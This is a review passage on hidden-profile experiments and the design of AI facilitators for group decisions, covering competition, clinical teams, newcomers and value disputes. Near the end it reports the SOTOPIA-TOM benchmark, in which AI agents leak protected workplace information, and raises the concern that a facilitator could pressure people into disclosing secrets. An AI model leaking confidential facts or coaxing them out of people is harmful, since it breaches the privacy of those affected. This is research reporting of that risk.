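*Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) compared cooperation and competition in groups of three French students, who had to work out which of four people had caused a road accident. Each group had 19 shared facts and nine unshared ones, three per member, and each member's facts pointed to a different innocent suspect. Members kept their fact sheets during the discussion, and the sheets showed which facts were shared. The experimenters told half the groups to find the best answer together, and told members of the other groups to outdo each other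 by being the first to offer it. No one in either condition earned a reward.

| | Experiment 1, cooperation | Experiment 1, competition | Experiment 2, cooperation | Experiment 2, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members were right | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups in which at least one member was right | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Unshared facts as a share of all facts mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
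| Statements ruling out a member's first suspect | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Competing members mentioned shared facts about as often as cooperating members did. They held back mainly unshared facts, which people in a pilot study had rated as more important. Toma and Butera suggest that competing members may have offered harmless facts to seem cooperative.

The instruction to be first also hurried people. In the first experiment, competitive groups talked for 131 seconds on average and cooperative groups for 216, because competitive discussions ended as soon as one member wanted to answer. Toma and Butera reply that someone in the cooperative groups had also proposed an answer after about 131 seconds. But those groups then had another 85 seconds to mention facts and persuade everyone. Hurry alone would probably have reduced mentions of shared facts as well as unshared ones, so at least some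 of the difference looks like deliberate withholding.

Mistrust statistically accounted for the drop in sharing in the second experiment. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because students rated their mistrust after the discussion. Also, one of the three questions was whether they had hesitated to communicate information, which is very close to the behaviour mistrust was supposed to explain.

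These experiments support the objection, but they also show that researchers can study rival motives with a hidden profile task. They may suggest a remedy too, since pay based on the group's performance can get less cooperative people to share, according to *If I share what I know will you listen* in Rutgers Business Review. An AI facilitator can't set anyone's pay, so it may achieve less where rewards favour withholding. Neither large facilitator trial gave members competing goals, so we don't know how much difference this makes.

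### How often do real decisions contain a hidden profile?

There is no good estimate of how often hidden profiles occur in real groups, because that would require knowing what every member of many real committees knew and which option was best. A simple calculation gives a rough starting point. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each fact in the three-person example favours A or B, and the members still have five shared facts and two unshared facts each. All three members would start out preferring the worse option about 3.5% of the time. At least two would do so about 15% of the time, and a majority vote would then choose the worse option.

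In real organisations, important news tends to spread and people brief each other before meetings, which should make hidden profiles rarer. But organisations also form committees from people who know different things, then send them all the same briefing paper. If somebody who wants option B wrote that paper, most of the shared facts will favour B, and the doubts will be scattered among individuals.

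Hidden profiles can also arise without any shared facts when facts matter in combination, as when the river's height and the dam's release together rule out the bridge. If people simply count facts, and the facts held by X, Y and Z each favour B, then the combined facts also favour B and there is no hidden profile. *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures* uses simulated agents to study facts that matter in combination, and finds that many possible argument structures can produce a hidden profile even when agents have no information in common. This widens the range of decisions that could contain one, but it does not show how many do.

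Even if only a few per cent of decisions contain a hidden profile, meetings may matter most for those decisions, since a vote would work just as well for many of the others. A facilitator would still have to be worth the time it takes in all the other meetings.

### Is it sensible to trust shared facts more?

Experimenters normally give participants only true facts, so a preference for shared facts counts as an error. Outside the laboratory, people have good reason to trust a report that several colleagues can confirm. If each colleague who checks a claim is right 70% of the time, and true and false claims are equally common, a claim that one colleague reports as true is 70% likely to be true. A claim that three colleagues independently report as true is 93% likely to be true. Three colleagues who all read the same email, however, provide no more evidence than one.

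The three-person example shows how far this defence goes. Assume that the shared facts are certain, that each unshared fact is true with probability r, and that a false fact adds nothing to an option's total. A then has an expected total of 1 + 6r, against 4 for B, so A is the better choice when r is above one half. Members who hear the unshared facts can therefore discount them quite heavily and still choose A.

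How much a group gains from hearing every fact also depends on which facts matter. *Can simple group heuristics detect hidden profiles in randomly generated environments* (2005) simulated groups with randomly distributed information, some of which contained hidden profiles. Performance depended on whether members shared and exchanged information on valid cues, which are attributes that indicate a better option, or on invalid ones. Groups did best overall when members pooled what they knew about one cue at a time and compared the options on it. Although this was a simulation, it suggests that an AI facilitator might do better to ask everyone about the most informative attribute than to collect facts on all of them. It should also ask anyone who gives a surprising answer how they know.

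### Doctors and crisis teams

Some evidence from medicine comes closer to real work. In a study by Larson and colleagues, physician teams made more accurate diagnoses when they mentioned more unshared facts, but not when they mentioned more shared ones.

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested whether a hidden profile led clinicians to the wrong diagnosis. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with a trained actor playing a patient. Some information appeared in all three versions and some in only one. For half the cases, information that appeared in only one version was crucial to the diagnosis. Teams made significantly more wrong diagnoses on those cases than on the control cases.

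This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond students choosing imaginary candidates. But the researchers assembled these teams for the study and decided what each member would see. On a ward, doctors can go back to the patient or order another test, so they have more chances to recover a missed fact. They may also miss facts that no interview contains. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on team meetings in paediatric cardiology, gives an example of an unshared fact: how the patient is doing now, which perhaps only one person in the meeting knows.

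The same article also addresses the worry that most trials of AI facilitators use typed chat while many real groups talk. According to the article, a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that groups communicating by computer brought up unshared facts and made decisions about as well as groups meeting face to face. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people respond to an AI the same way in both settings.

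Crisis teams also have to pool information, but sharing more of it may not improve their performance. Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018), in *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, recorded 12 teams during a simulated emergency of about three hours at the Port of Rotterdam. Fire, police and medical officers each knew part of the situation, which involved casualties and leaking chemicals. The order in which teams shared information predicted their performance, but the amount did not. Twelve teams are too few to rule out a benefit from sharing more, but measuring only how much information they shared would not have distinguished the stronger teams from the weaker ones.

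### Friends, strangers and newcomers

People who know each other may need less help with a hidden profile. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, gave a murder mystery to groups of three acquaintances, three strangers, or two acquaintances and a stranger. When each member held clues that the others lacked, the groups that included acquaintances were more likely than the groups of strangers to identify the culprit. When everyone had all the clues, the strangers did best.

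The discussions suggest why. Strangers mostly combined their opinions, which works well if each person's opinion is based on all the evidence. Acquaintances pooled their information, which was necessary when the clues were unshared. An AI facilitator that gets strangers to pool facts may therefore add less to a team that already does so, and it could slow down a group that needs only a vote.

Groups may make less use of unshared information when it comes from a newcomer. The news site Silicon Canals describes a 2026 experiment by Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West in which two people chatted online for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot. A third person then joined them to choose among four applicants. One member of each team held all the extra facts that made the best applicant stand out. When that member was one of the original pair, 28.7% of teams chose correctly, compared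 with 15% when it was the newcomer. The researchers also gave members fake scores on a test of judging people. Teams chose correctly more often when the person with the key facts had a high score (23.5%) than a low one (16.0%), but this difference could be due to chance.

The newcomer result comes from 370 teams, which is much more data than most studies in this field have, although the researchers did not preregister their predictions. The result is compatible with the murder mystery study, where every member had useful clues, so groups did not depend on one person for all of them. A facilitator could ask a newcomer to speak first, but it would also need to notice when the others ignore the answer.

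### Facts that should stay private

A facilitator that tries to bring out every unshared fact can do harm. Suppose a company is planning layoffs, and the human resources manager knows that one employee is on protected leave. The manager may need to tell the others which dates are lawful, but must not reveal who is on leave. Health workers face similar limits, which are not always clear. *Patient Privacy and Integrated Care*, which discusses the law in New South Wales, raises the question of who belongs to a patient's healthcare team and how much they can tell each other without the patient's direct consent.

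The layoff example comes from YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, a set of 160 workplace scenarios for groups of three to five AI agents. Each agent starts with some facts that it may share with everyone, some that it may send only in private messages, and some that it must keep secret. A language model reads the whole conversation and scores four things:

- whether agents gave permitted facts to the right people through the right channel
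- whether they asked the right agent for what they lacked
- how often they leaked protected information
- how quickly they obtained what they needed.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, which is the fourth root of their product. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. An agent therefore can't make up for a serious leak by being quick and talkative.

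GPT-5 did best of six models, with an overall score of 62%, but all six struggled to seek out information. Replacing GPT-4o's basic prompt with one based on tracking what other agents believe cut its rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7% and raised its overall score from 15% to 40%, so discretion and useful sharing can improve together. Newer models may do better. The benchmark tests agents as members of a group, so it does not measure how often a facilitator would pressure people into revealing secrets.

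Some researchers argue that withholding can help even when nothing is confidential. *Sensemaking at work*, a study of IT firms, reports a positive link between better decisions and withholding information for a stated reason. It attributes this to managers filtering what they pass on, which protects decision-makers from overload. This link does not prove that withholding improved the decisions, and a manager can't filter well without knowing what the others need. In a hidden profile, a fact that seems minor to the member who leaves it out may be the one that would have changed the group's choice.

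### Disputes without a correct option

Many groups disagree about values, and no set of facts could prove one side right. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, is an AI mediator for such disputes. Participants write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements of common ground, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows participants the winning statement. Participants criticise it, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

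People endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the revised ones tended to give minority views more weight. These outcomes are sensible to measure when the aim is common ground, but a hidden profile task doesn't measure any of them.

The behaviour that succeeds on one kind of task could even cause failure on the other. Before their discussion, X, Y and Z all prefer B. A mediator that looked for common ground would write a statement in favour of B, and all three would probably endorse it. The mediator would then have succeeded at its own task but left the group with the worse option. A facilitator that keeps asking for missing facts would make the opposite mistake with people who agree on the effects of a lower voting age but disagree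 about whether it would be fair.

Most real decisions involve both facts and values. A hiring panel can be wrong about a candidate's record and also disagree about how much teaching should count. A hidden profile task can test whether an AI helps correct the factual errors, but testing whether it helps with the disagreement requires other measures, such as whether members feel the outcome represents them.

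### Making the task more realistic

Confidential facts are the easiest to add. Researchers could give Z a note about a colleague's illness that has no bearing on A or B, tell Z to keep it private, and count how often the facilitator's questions lead Z to reveal it. In a harder version, the secret would be relevant and Z would have to warn the group about B without saying why.

To create mixed motives, researchers could pay everyone for choosing A but offer Z a smaller private bonus if B wins. They could also make a2 false and let X check it against a document. Scoring the decision on the true facts alone would show whether the facilitator helped the group catch the error or spread it in a summary. Researchers should introduce these changes one at a time at first, because if a group fails with all of them at once, it will be hard to tell which one caused the failure.

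Studying standing teams over repeated meetings takes more effort. Researchers could recruit existing teams, give half of them the AI for three meetings, and then hold a fourth meeting without it to see whether any better habits last. Each meeting would need a different task, and the early favourite would have to be right in some of them so that teams don't learn to distrust their first choice.

Repeated meetings of the same teams also provide less evidence than the same number of meetings by separate groups, because a team that does well once tends to do well again. If each team meets k times and results from the same team have a correlation of ρ, N meetings in total provide about as much information on the average success rate as N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If 40 teams meet four times each and ρ is 0.3, their 160 decisions are equivalent to about 84 decisions by separate groups.
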